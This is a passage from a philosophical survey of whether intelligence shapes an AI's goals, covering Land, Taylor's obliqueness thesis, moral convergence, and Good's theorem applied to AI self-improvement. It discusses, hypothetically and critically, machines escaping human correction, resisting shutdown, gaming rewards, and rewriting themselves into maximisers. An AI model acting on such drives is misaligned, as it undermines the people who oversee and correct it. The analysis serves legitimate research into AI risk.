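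The last step extends the argument to other minds, and this inference is even weaker. A chess player who wants to win has good reason to think hard, but no reason to want a more intelligent opponent. Land argues that a superior mind would answer any problem better, so anyone who takes their problems seriously should want superior minds to exist. This follows only if the superior mind would work on our problems rather than use its intelligence against us.

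Land finishes with a slogan about Pythia, his name for a superintelligent machine, after the priestess of the oracle at Delphi. Whatever we consistently want leads through Pythia, he says, so Pythia is what we really want. Negarestani replies that he needs oxygen to write, but writing is what he wants. He suspects that the slogan's appeal comes from economics, where Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk described how longer and more roundabout methods of production can yield more. A fisherman may spend a month weaving nets before he catches anything, but the weaving is worthwhile only because of the fish, and that would still be true if it took a year.

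As a fallback, Land says that if argument can't settle the matter, we can still ask which side will win. He expects minds that improve themselves without restraint to beat minds that hold back. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* develops that prediction into an argument from selection. The prediction is about competition, and it can't repair the argument from deliberation, even if one adds an inference from winning to being good.

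### Human values and fixed goals

Jessica Taylor, an alignment writer who used to work at MIRI, thinks that Land still refutes one common version of orthogonality, which says that people already have their values and that intelligence should serve those values. Taylor replies that these values apply to the real world only after people have elaborated and modified them by thinking.

Someone who cares about protecting nature, for example, may have to decide whether that includes a forest that survives only because rangers shoot the deer, or a species that biologists have altered to resist a disease. Their original value doesn't settle these questions. They have to think, and by the end they may care about something a little different. An instruction to hold human values fixed and merely apply intelligence to them would leave many such cases undecided.

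This is a good defence of some thinking about values, and it makes refusing all such thinking look unattractive, but it is a weaker defence of Land's conclusion. People can learn a lot of mathematics without changing what they care about. When reflection does change a value, they often approve because the change fits a more general value they already held, as when concern for suffering leads someone to stop eating meat, whereas the pill offers no such continuity.

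Taylor also doubts that the will-to-think rules out a machine with fixed goals. The more technical versions of the orthogonality thesis are mostly about artificial minds, which need not resemble a person with a vague attachment to nature. If engineers could define a goal precisely enough for a machine to act on, the machine might never need to work out what it values. Her defence therefore supports Land most on human deliberation and does little to rule out the paperclip machine.

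### Arguments from power and from reason

Two other philosophers connect intelligence with value in ways that resemble Land's but start from different ideas. Vincent Le, who defends Land, bases his version on Friedrich Nietzsche's view that living things seek above all to exert their strength. Le argues that an agent needs some power to bring about whatever it wills, so whoever wills an end must also will power. Since intelligence is a form of power, perhaps the greatest, he concludes that every will is partly a will to intelligence.

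Le's argument has the advantage of applying to anything that wills, including a machine that has never wondered about its values, while Land's argument from deliberation applies only to agents that ask whether to think. But Le's argument makes power a *condition* of willing, and a condition doesn't have to be a goal. People need oxygen to will anything, but oxygen doesn't have to be one of their goals. The argument also supports only as much power as the end requires. Someone who wants to water a garden needs the power to carry a can, and further power adds nothing to the watering. Nietzsche could answer that living things want power for itself, whatever they think they want. That would make power a goal, but it is a psychological claim about living things that would need evidence and might not be true of machines at all.

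Le (2019) also takes Land's side against Negarestani. *Spirit in the Crypt* describes how Negarestani moved from Land's nihilism to the rationalism of his book *Intelligence and Spirit*, which draws on G. W. F. Hegel and the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. For these philosophers, thinking means taking part in giving and asking for reasons. According to Negarestani, Le regards this as a dogmatic humanism. In Le's view, more intelligent minds will correct our illusions better than our discussions can, and only time will tell what was right.

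Negarestani agrees with Land that intelligence is closely tied to the good, and that humans have no fixed essence to protect. In his rationalist view, minds approach the Good by realising intelligence, an idea with roots in Plato. A mind does this by making itself and the world more intelligible, and by revising its aims when it meets better reasons. Becoming more capable isn't enough. In the Triple Ampersand essay, he says that intelligence nobody can render intelligible "is not intelligence". He requires that others be able to question and correct whatever claims authority over them, but not that a mind be transparent in advance.

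For Land, a machine that escapes human correction to improve itself is doing what intelligence naturally does. Negarestani would deny that this gives the machine any authority. But he thinks a machine that could bind itself by reasons would gain the standing of a person, and people would have a duty not to use it as a tool. He therefore expects people and such machines to have obligations to each other, which have no counterpart in Land's posts.

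Negarestani's position is easier to accept as an account of what makes intelligence admirable than as a prediction, because his definition of intelligence doesn't imply that powerful machines will be answerable to anybody. He can refuse to call the paperclip machine intelligent if it never gives or asks for reasons, but it will still outplan everyone who wants to switch it off.

He also uses Land's favourite kind of argument against him. He points out that anyone who says only time will tell is offering a reason while claiming that reasons are obsolete. This works against a defender of Land who argues that argument has no authority. But it has the same limit as Land's version, because a person who gives a reason takes on a duty to answer objections to it, which is much less than a commitment to realising the Good.

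## Views that link goals to intelligence without making intelligence the good

Someone can reject Land's conclusion without accepting Bostrom's. Becoming more intelligent may change what an agent wants even if the agent doesn't end up wanting intelligence. Jessica Taylor thinks that greater intelligence changes an agent's goals but doesn't determine what they become. Moral convergence is the older and more hopeful view that a sufficiently intelligent agent learns what is right and then wants to do it.

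### Obliqueness

In "The Obliqueness Thesis" (2024), Taylor returns to Bostrom's graph of goals against intelligence. Land's alternative to orthogonality is a "diagonal", which Taylor reconstructs as the claim that all final goals tend towards a single point as intelligence rises. Taylor rejects both orthogonality and the diagonal. She thinks values tend to change as intelligence increases, but that very intelligent agents can still want different things. She calls this relation oblique because an oblique line runs at an angle between the orthogonal and the diagonal.

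Her main argument is that it takes intelligence to have coherent preferences. A circular preference among tea, coffee and juice costs an agent money but is easy to spot. Most inconsistencies are harder to find. Suppose a dealer offers the paperclip machine tickets on two different mathematical conjectures. Each ticket pays 100 clips if its conjecture is true. A long proof, which the machine hasn't found, shows that exactly one of the conjectures is true. The machine gives each conjecture a 60 percent chance and buys both tickets for 59 clips each, so it spends 118 clips for a guaranteed return of 100.

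To avoid such losses, the machine has to find the hidden connections between its choices, and in a complicated world no realistic computer could find them all. A simple agent will therefore make choices that no single utility function can explain. A very intelligent agent will come closer to having a utility function, partly because others would otherwise exploit it. Taylor concludes that goals and intelligence can't vary independently. Perfectly coherent preferences fit awkwardly with a weak mind, and badly incoherent ones would keep a mind from becoming very intelligent. She also thinks defenders of orthogonality avoid this issue when they describe agents with utility functions, because that description already assumes extreme intelligence.

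A defender can reply that the machine with the tickets wanted paperclips throughout, and that learning the mathematics it lacked would not change this goal. On this view, coherence limits the form of an agent's preferences but not their content, so a highly intelligent paperclip maker is still possible.

Taylor answers that beliefs and values are hard to separate. Consider two gardeners deciding whether to plant early, with invented numbers for how much they care about each result:

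| | Chance of frost | Value if frost comes | Value if it doesn't | Expected value of planting early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gardener | 1/4 | −12 | +2 | −1.5 |
| Second gardener | 1/2 | −6 | +3 | −1.5 |

Both wait, although the first fears the loss more and the second thinks it likelier. The trick works for any agent. If $w$ ranges over the ways the world might be, $U(a,w)$ is the value of doing $a$ in world $w$, and $g(w)$ is any positive weight, then

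$$\sum_{w} P(w)\,U(a,w) \;=\; \sum_{w} \big[P(w)\,g(w)\big]\left[\frac{U(a,w)}{g(w)}\right]$$

Moving the weight from the values to the probabilities leaves every choice the same. (The new probabilities may need rescaling to add up to one, which doesn't affect the choices either. For the gardeners, $g$ is 2 for frost and 2/3 for no frost.) So behaviour alone doesn't show which part of an agent's choices comes from its beliefs and which from its values. If intelligence changes beliefs, Taylor argues, we shouldn't be confident that it leaves values unchanged. She adds that the argument from the alien's offer already replaces a value, the desire for paperclips, with a belief that somebody will pay for them.

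Taylor considers this weaker than the argument from coherence, and she seems right. If both gardeners read a century of weather records, they would stop agreeing, because the records would correct their estimates of frost without changing how much each of them minds losing the plants.

Taylor's better illustration is logical induction, a method that researchers at MIRI devised for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Programs bet on the statements as in a betting market, and a theorem prover settles the bets it can. Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted, and different versions of the method can end up giving them different probabilities. These probabilities still change as the method works out more, because they have to fit with its other results. Taylor suspects that values, too, change with further thought without converging on one answer.

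This shows what an oblique mind could be like, but not that every capable mind must be one. An engineer might still build a machine that keeps its paperclip goal separate from its beliefs. Taylor grants that such a machine may be possible in theory, but she doubts that the simple ways of separating a mind's goals from its beliefs would keep working in a powerful system.

Her shorter argument against the diagonal is that coherence rules out circular preferences and guaranteed losses but doesn't determine what an agent wants. Two machines can both be perfectly coherent even if one ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips and the other by the number of rabbits. They can also start with different probabilities for claims that no evidence could test. Even so, Taylor thinks that Land is closer to the truth than Bostrom. She guesses that goals are about three degrees off the diagonal, but admits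 that it's unclear what the number would measure, so it shows little more than which view she leans toward.

### What a rabbit wants from the stars

In a review of Land's writing, Taylor asked which arrangement of stars into "computronium" a rabbit would prefer. Computronium is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Suppose engineers could turn a distant star cluster into either one enormous computer or a million small ones. A rabbit prefers clover to bark, and a burrow to an open field when a hawk is overhead. It might be indifferent between two equally good patches of clover. But it can't represent the choice between the computers, so it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them.

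Now suppose the rabbit becomes much more intelligent. It learns that stars supply energy and that a computer could run a simulated meadow, in which simulated rabbits eat simulated clover. One huge computer could run a single large meadow, or a million small ones could run separate meadows that wouldn't all fail together. The rabbit can now prefer one of these options to the other. But it also has to decide whether simulated clover counts as clover, and nothing in its earlier life settles that. It might decide that the taste mattered and want as many simulated meadows as possible, while its equally intelligent twin might decide that the plant mattered and want the stars to keep shining on real fields.

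Neither of the twin rabbits could have had its new preference without the new concepts, so these goals depend on intelligence. But the twins still disagree, so their intelligence didn't determine their goals.

Careful defenders of orthogonality can accept all this. Bostrom already requires that a goal be able to guide the agent's decisions, which a goal about computronium can't do in an ordinary rabbit. The example is more of a problem for anyone who hopes to give a superintelligence present human values as they are, because people may be about as unable to form goals for the far future as the rabbit is to form goals about the stars.

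Taylor finds signs of the same process in people. She says those who have thought longest about certain puzzles are more likely to accept some unintuitive conclusions, such as that most people are far too cautious about bets, or that being the same person doesn't depend on keeping the same atoms. She thinks reflection pushes values towards greater symmetry. The pattern is weak evidence for this, because people who enjoy such puzzles are an unusual group and have often read the same arguments.

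### Kant, Hume and a morality explosion

Moral convergence is the view that intelligent agents will become good, which Taylor doesn't predict. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed it in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010) by contrasting Hume with Kant. On the Humean view, a system can have any values, however intelligent and rational it is. On the Kantian view, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational being would be fully moral. If the Kantian view is right and intelligence goes with rationality, an intelligence explosion should lead to a "morality explosion".

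Chalmers thought even this had a drawback, because people would find it harder to control the values of later machines. A sufficiently intelligent machine might reject its predecessors' values as irrational. He leaned towards Hume but wasn't certain. He thought engineers could certainly build some systems whose goals are separate from their reasoning, but it wasn't obvious to him that human minds work that way, or that separating the two is an effective route to advanced AI.

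The weak point in the Kantian inference is the step from intelligence to rationality. Chalmers noted that Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality. In that case, a machine could be superb at engineering and politics but lack rationality in Kant's sense. According to an essay from Oxford University Press (2015), Kantian convergence may apply only to agents with conscious goals, plans and values, and a machine might be extremely effective without having any of these.

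People also cite history in favour of convergence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has observed that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Dung (2024) argues against convergence in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, but grants in a summary of the paper that this record arguably supports a link between intelligence and moral thinking. The link is loose at best, since the physicists Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates, were committed Nazis. All these scientists also had human brains and upbringings, so their record is weak evidence about a machine that has neither.

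### One kind of intelligence or two

Müller and Cannon reach a similar doubt about orthogonality without assuming that Kant was right. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they argue that the usual case for AI as a threat to human survival uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. In this premise, they take intelligence to be general, the human kind but more of it. The other premise is the orthogonality thesis, in which they take intelligence to be instrumental, or skill at finding means to a given end. They think each premise is true in its own sense, but that the two can't be combined into a valid argument.

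They then try to use one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, orthogonality looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a machine that far exceeds people in nearly every domain should be able to too.

If both are about instrumental intelligence, the danger is hard to explain. A chess program deals only with the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as who controls its electricity. People also consider things outside the game, as when an adult lets a small child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do this would not also ask whether winning matters. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a vastly improved Go program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not that killing all humans has negative utility.

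Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine can think both thoughts, but considering a claim is different from accepting it. For example, more intelligence makes an agent *less* likely to accept that the moon is green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone has no negative utility for this machine, other things being equal, and an intelligent machine will see that. If the term means more suffering than pleasure, the machine may well agree that killing everyone has negative utility, but Häggström expects it to respond, "Yes, but so what".

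This also explains why the line isn't arbitrary. The machine thinks about electricity because a power cut would make it lose games, whereas asking whether winning is worthwhile doesn't usually help it win. Intelligence in the narrow sense is general in range but still instrumental. Müller and Cannon's argument requires general intelligence to include a tendency to replace final goals, and the ability to think about those goals doesn't imply such a tendency.

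They can still point to people, who do revise their goals. Häggström suggests that we do so partly because we are confused about what we want. Dung suggests that basic drives may be the right comparison, since people don't revise their goal of eating or breathing. Hunger strikers complicate this comparison, but they still get hungry, so they override the drive more than they revise it. Many people change their deepest commitments after honest reflection, so neither suggestion is a strong argument about humans, but machines don't have to resemble us in this respect.

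### The machine that knows and doesn't care

The standard reply to moral convergence is that an agent can know what is right and not care. Con artists, for example, often understand trust very well and can tell exactly which lie would hurt a victim most, which makes them better at their work. Dung accepts that a superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions and write the best ethics papers. But skill at ethics is part of intelligence, which the orthogonality thesis separates from final goals. A paperclip maker would have no motive to act on its excellent ethics papers, though it might sell them to buy materials for more paperclips.

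People who work on AI alignment often make a related point with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care", which is about knowing what one's makers meant rather than what is morally right. Some critics answer that modern chatbots usually follow instructions as well as understand them. But developers train chatbots to follow instructions, so this is evidence that training can instil a motive along with the understanding, not that understanding produces the motive by itself.

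Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which intelligence might make a machine treat people well. Kindness might serve the machine's other goals, or the machine might have a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge each insufficient or unlikely unless people design for it.

Moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, have an answer. Häggström describes what they need and calls it a "Tall Order":

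- There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them (he calls this moral cognitivism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them (moral internalism).

If all three are true, the machine that knows and doesn't care is impossible. Häggström admits that his defence of fixed goals would then fail. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a brilliant paperclip maker couldn't discover a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never really have had paperclips as its final goal. He later conceded that this answer was somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of that kind are possible.

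Philosophers take these claims seriously. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey, about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably smaller.

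Many internalists also hold a weaker version of internalism, in which a moral judgment motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or motivates them only slightly. A machine might not be normal in the relevant way, or its goal of making paperclips might outweigh a weak moral motive.

Dung's main objection applies even to strong internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motive to avoid it. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such people can exist, but they say that the professor isn't making a genuine moral judgment and is perhaps using "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong. They can say the same of a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, which Dung calls "not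 comforting".

The realist can also argue that a machine that doesn't make genuine moral judgments fails to grasp something, so it isn't superior to people in every domain. Müller and Cannon similarly doubt that moral insight is possible without moral motivation. But this only settles what to call the machine. To show that it won't exist, or won't be dangerous, the realist has to show that lacking moral insight would also make it worse at science, strategy or persuasion.

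Drawing partly on research into psychopaths, the philosopher Peter Railton proposes that learning to respond to evidence and to ethically relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. If so, engineers couldn't easily remove the ethical side without damaging general problem-solving. Dung replies that this concerns moral abilities rather than moral motives. That reply may be too hasty, because responding to someone's pain can mean caring about it as well as noticing it. Railton's proposal is the realist's best argument, but it is an empirical hypothesis about how minds develop and doesn't show that a brilliant, indifferent machine is impossible.

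Dung thinks current AI research gives some evidence against such a connection. In reinforcement learning, developers can train capable systems on almost any reward, including pointless ones. Programs trained on video games have learned to collect points by going in circles instead of playing as intended. He admits that nobody knows whether such a wide range of rewards could also produce systems that can handle complex tasks across the real world. The evidence is also limited because the reward used in training may not be what the trained system ends up pursuing, as human evolution suggests.

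### Implications for the two questions

For the goal question, obliqueness implies that more intelligent agents will have more coherent goals, some about things simpler agents can't conceive of, but not that they will seek still more intelligence. The machine that lost clips on the tickets has a reason to study mathematics only because it wants clips. If it expects studying to change what it wants, it also has a reason to stop studying.

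Obliqueness leaves open whether an intelligence explosion would be good, but it makes the question harder to answer by asking whether the explosion would satisfy the values people have now, because those values may not yet apply to much of what it would produce. Taylor compares the situation to steering a boat in a strong current, where the captain has to go largely with the water and still choose a course. One reader objected that if superintelligent machines can end up with different values, making sure they have good ones is as important as ever. Taylor replied that people would have less influence and could pass on only a translation of their values. The reader still has a point, since some translations may be far better than others.

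On the moral convergence view, an intelligence explosion would be morally good because it would produce agents that do what is right, though it might not be good for people. Bostrom considers the possibility that the correct morality is to maximise pleasure. A perfectly moral machine might then turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggests a compromise that would set the Milky Way aside for humans and other animals and use about a hundred billion other galaxies to maximise pleasure. But if every superintelligence must follow the true morality, people couldn't insist on that compromise. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome, although they don't advocate it.

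Moral convergence implies that a superintelligent agent would seek more intelligence only as far as morality allowed. It might improve its mind to cure a disease or resolve a hard moral problem, but it wouldn't cover farmland with computers while people starved. Land, by contrast, treats further intelligence as the aim.

Agents' final goals might also converge only partially. Häggström, taking up a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, pictures an agent's final goal as a point that moves when the agent revises the goal. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, and always comes to rest in the same place if moral convergence holds. But there might instead be, say, five resting places, only two of which leave room for people. The builders of the first superintelligent machine would then have to choose a starting goal that leads to one of those two.

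## When more intelligence is worth its cost to an agent

Being smarter may help an agent reach its goals, wherever those goals come from. Omohundro (2008) concluded that almost all AIs will have a drive to improve themselves, meaning a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. He reasoned that a system that chooses actions by predicting their consequences can also predict the consequences of changing its own software or hardware. Many changes would do damage, but some would make the system better at reaching its goals. Such improvements "last forever", so a single one can help with every later decision.

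Bostrom is more cautious. His instrumental convergence thesis covers a wide range of final goals and a wide range of *situations*, and people often forget the situations. He expects many kinds of agent to seek better reasoning and more information, but an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. (Bostrom sees something similar in academics who get tenure.)

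To tell when an agent is more like Omohundro's AI than the sea squirt, we need a way to measure the value of better thinking. The usual starting point is a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, two years after his paper on the ultraintelligent machine.

### Good's theorem

Good's three-page note answered a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about why it is better to base decisions on all the evidence we have. Ayer imagined someone betting on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the bettor knows. Ayer asked why it is better to bet using the second probability if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that, by the agent's own estimate, decisions based on more evidence have at least as high an expected utility, as long as the evidence is free.

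Others saw this before him. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson made a closely related argument in a 1931 paper (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*), and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s that he never published.

Suppose an agent must choose an option $a$ without knowing which state $s$ the world is in. It can choose now, or first make a free observation with possible results $e$. The theorem is that

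$$\sum_{e} P(e)\,\max_{a}\sum_{s}P(s\mid e)\,U(a,s)\;\;\ge\;\;\max_{a}\sum_{s}P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

The left side is the expected utility of looking and then choosing, and the right side is that of choosing now. The proof is short:

1. Multiplying $P(e)$ by $P(s\mid e)$ gives $P(s,e)$, the probability that the state is $s$ and the result is $e$. So the left side equals $\sum_e \max_a \sum_s P(s,e)\,U(a,s)$.
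2. Adding $P(s,e)$ over all the results gives $P(s)$. So the right side equals $\max_a \sum_e \sum_s P(s,e)\,U(a,s)$.
3. Call the best option without looking $a^*$. After each result, the agent can still choose $a^*$, and it will choose something else only if that has a higher expected utility.
4. So each result contributes at least as much to the left side as $a^*$ would, and the total on the left is at least as large as the total on the right.

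In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation. A government that picks the best tax regime for each American state will raise at least as much total income as one that must use a single regime everywhere, because it could pick the same regime for every state.

Looking is strictly better if there is some chance of a result that would make $a^*$ no longer the best choice. Otherwise, the observation has no value for the decision.

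The theorem is about expected value, so it doesn't guarantee a better outcome every time. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so they would stay in. If they learn that it isn't raining, going out is worth 10 on average, so they go. If it is windy, they get 6 instead of 8, even though what they learned was true. Checking for rain before deciding is still worthwhile, because it raises the expected value from 8 to about 9.3.

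### From better information to better reasoning

An upgrade to an agent's mind isn't an observation, but the theorem covers some kinds of thinking too. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, considers an agent that receives no new evidence and simply thinks about a subject. Its beliefs will change in ways it can't list in advance. The theorem still holds if the agent trusts the beliefs it will end up with, which requires roughly that

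$$P\big(q \mid P_{\text{later}}(q)=x\big)=x$$

Here $q$ is any claim about the world. If the agent trusts its calculations, then supposing they will end by giving $q$ a probability of, say, 0.8, it should give $q$ that probability now. It can then treat each possible conclusion like the result of an observation, so the earlier proof still applies.

Better reasoning can also help an agent think of options it had missed. If the agent evaluates them correctly, having these extra options can't lower the expected utility of its choice, since all the old options are still available.

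But an intelligence upgrade differs from an observation in three ways. First, standard decision theory assumes an agent that already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent could still learn from a thermometer reading, but a proof would tell it nothing new, so better reasoning is useful only to agents that fall short of this ideal, as all real ones do. Second, an upgrade can affect thousands of decisions, while one observation often informs only one. Third, an upgrade may change how an agent uses information, or even what it wants, which reading a thermometer does not.

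### A worked example

Suppose the paperclip machine has one lorry and needs wire each morning. The wire is at the north depot with probability 0.6 and at the south depot with probability 0.4, independently each day. The machine makes 100 paperclips that day if the lorry goes to the right depot, and none otherwise. Unaided, it should always send the lorry north, which yields an average of 60 paperclips a day.

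Now suppose it can install a forecasting program that names the right depot with probability $q$, wherever the wire is. If $q$ is 0.8, the probabilities are:

| | Wire is north | Wire is south |
|---|---|---|
| Program predicts north | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Program predicts south | 0.12 | 0.32 |

In both rows the prediction is more likely to be right than wrong, so the machine should follow it. It will then be right with probability 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8, and will make 80 clips a day on average, a gain of 20.

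If $q$ is only 0.6, a prediction of south makes the two depots equally likely, so the machine never has a reason to go south. The program still provides information, since a prediction of north raises the probability of north from 60 to about 69 percent. But the lorry was going north anyway, so the machine still averages 60 clips. For any $q$ of at least 0.6, the average is $100q$ clips.

This also limits how much intelligence can be worth. A perfect forecaster would make 100 clips a day, so no agent could gain more than 40 clips a day by choosing the right depot. To gain more, it would have to use its intelligence on something else, such as buying a second lorry.

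Suppose the program costs 500 clips. At 20 extra clips a day, it breaks even after 25 days. A machine with no fixed end date may instead care less about clips the later they come. If a clip tomorrow is worth $\delta$ times as much as a clip today, the total gain is

$$20+20\delta+20\delta^2+\dots=\frac{20}{1-\delta}$$

This equals 500 when $\delta$ is 0.96, a value at which a clip 17 days away counts about half as much as one today. The gains are worth 400 at 0.95, so the machine should refuse, and about 667 at 0.97, so it should buy. A slight difference in patience can therefore determine whether a machine seeks intelligence.

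Later upgrades are harder to justify in this example. Raising the accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 10 clips a day, so if the upgrade again uses resources worth 500 clips, the agent needs 50 days to make them up. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 5 clips a day, so the agent needs 100 days.

Omohundro's AI would also face many different problems, often without knowing in advance which ones. Pettigrew shows that Good's theorem still holds in this case, provided the agent takes into account which problem it faces. But the value of an upgrade depends on the mix of problems. Suppose that on half of all days the wire is at the north depot with probability 0.9, and the machine can tell which kind of day it is. On those days, north is still more likely even when the program predicts south, so a program with an accuracy of 0.8 adds nothing. The average gain falls to 10 clips a day, and the program takes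 50 days to break even.

### How the goal structure changes the answer

The table shows how machines with different goal structures should respond when each is offered a program with an accuracy of 0.8 in exchange for 500 clips. Every machine runs for 100 days except the one that makes a single decision. The wire is at the north depot with probability 0.6 each day.

| Goal structure | Effect of the upgrade | Verdict |
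|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon maximiser | Expected output rises from 6,000 clips to 7,500 | Buys |
| One-shot agent, which makes a single decision | Gains 20 clips, costs 500 | Refuses |
| Myopic agent, which counts only today's clips | Gains 20 clips today, costs 500 today | Refuses |
| Agent for which an expected 5,000 clips is good enough | Both options are good enough | May do either |
| Agent whose utility stops rising at 5,000 clips | Chance of falling short drops from 1.7 percent to almost zero | Buys, unless the change has even a small extra cost |
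| Agent that values staying unchanged as much as 2,000 clips | Gains 1,500 clips net, loses the equivalent of 2,000 | Refuses |
| Agent indifferent between all outcomes | Makes no difference | No reason either way |

Omohundro's argument fits the long-horizon maximiser best. In Bostrom's extreme case, an agent with fairly unbounded goals could become the first superintelligence and so shape the whole future. An upgrade would then gain it far more than a few clips a day, so it would value intelligence very highly.

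A single decision can also justify an upgrade if enough depends on it. If the right depot held wire for 10,000 clips, the program would add 2,000 clips to the first day's expected output, and the one-shot agent would buy it. So limiting a machine to one task doesn't by itself stop it from seeking intelligence.

Myopia does not always keep an agent from improving itself. If the seller lets the myopic agent have the program now and pay tomorrow, the agent accepts, because it gains 20 clips today and ignores the later payment. It would accept even if the factory were closing the day after. So someone who makes a machine myopic to prevent self-improvement also has to make sure that the costs come before the benefits.

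A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option above some threshold. If 5,000 expected clips are enough, the machine can send its lorry north every day without making itself more intelligent. But Stuart Armstrong has argued that a satisficer may still turn itself into a maximiser. One of its options is to rewrite its own program so that it makes as many clips as it can. If that yields an expected 7,500 clips, it is also acceptable. The satisficer may find this the easiest option, because it can leave the planning to the maximiser it becomes.

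The argument shows that satisficing permits this change, but not that a satisficer will make it. The machine's choice depends on which acceptable option it finds first. Designers could make it consider easy, familiar actions before any change to itself, and then it would probably send the lorry north. But in that case the order of the search would restrain the machine, rather than its goal. If the threshold were raised to an expected 7,000 clips, going north every day would no longer be enough, and the machine would have to buy the program or find some other improvement.

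An agent whose utility has a ceiling is different because it still maximises, even though extra clips eventually stop adding utility. To make 5,000 clips unaided, it must guess right on at least 50 of the 100 days. It will probably guess right on about 60, but it has a 1.7 percent chance of falling short. With the program, it needs 55 right guesses to cover the program's cost too, and it expects 80. Its risk of falling short is then less than one in a million, so the ceiling doesn't stop it from buying the program.

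Bostrom makes the same point about an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent continues as long as nothing else would serve its goal better.

But this motive is very weak, because buying the program raises the capped machine's expected utility by only about 4 clips. If the machine also had a penalty equal to 5 clips for tampering with its own software, it would refuse. The earlier machine that stopped counting at 950,000 clips refused even without such a penalty, because a failed upgrade would have left it below that number.

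The agent that values staying unchanged has its price as well. If it ran for more than 125 days, the extra clips would outweigh the 2,000 it puts on keeping its mind as it is. Only an agent that valued this above any number of clips would always refuse. Other goals are directly opposed to growth, such as the desire to be stupid that Bostrom mentions. People sometimes have milder preferences of this kind. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel and so refuses to find out who the villain is, even for free. (Agents that want knowledge as an end have the opposite preference, and would pay for the program even if it never affected where the lorry went.)

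A machine that refuses to change its mind could still get the benefits another way. Ahmed and Salow point out that an agent doesn't have to learn a fact to make its actions depend on it. Someone can program a computer to place one bet if a coin has a certain composition and another if it doesn't, and never find out which it was. Likewise, the machine could fit its lorry with a receiver that steers it to whichever depot is sending a signal. It would get more wire without learning where the wire was. Omohundro's argument therefore supports improving an agent's control over results more directly than it supports improving its mind.

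Every outcome has the same utility for the indifferent agent, so both sides of Good's inequality are equal and the 500 clips don't matter to it. Whether it buys the program depends on how it breaks ties.

The table doesn't tell us how common each goal structure is, which is a separate question.

### Where the theorem fails

Good's theorem applies only to free information, and an agent always gives up something to improve its mind. The simplest remedy is to subtract the value of what it gives up from the benefit, as with the forecasting program. This includes the value of whatever else the agent could have done with its time.

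Some mistakes may not be worth correcting. Taylor's argument from coherence suggests that a machine that buys inconsistent bets can be certain to lose clips. Bostrom replies that an agent has little to lose from some inconsistent beliefs if it never bets or doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers. It should leave those beliefs inconsistent if finding the relevant proof would take more resources than it is likely to lose on the bets.

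Thinking can be a mistake if it never ends, even when it is free. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and put off its decision a little longer. At each moment Good's theorem seems to favour waiting, so the agent never acts. The agent's mistake is applying the theorem to each delay separately. It should instead compare whole strategies, including thinking for an hour and then choosing.

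The theorem also assumes that the agent will use the information well. Skyrms's example is Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks aren't dangerous. He doesn't trust the beliefs he would have afterwards, so he arranges not to hear the song, and to be unable to steer the ship if he does. Another of Skyrms's characters learns correctly from the evidence but then compulsively picks the worst option. An agent could similarly distrust an upgrade that made it cleverer but overconfident. It might also worry that the upgrade would change its goals, a risk that has its own literature. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, thinks self-improvement is less likely than most models assume.

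Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger failure, in which the agent responds to its evidence in the standard way and still does worse. In their example, a clock has sixty possible hand positions and no markings, and an observer who looks at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position. The observer can bet on odd or even, and may look before deciding. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins, so without looking, neither is worth buying. If the hand is at 53, looking leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the observer bets on even and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so the observer would do better not to look.

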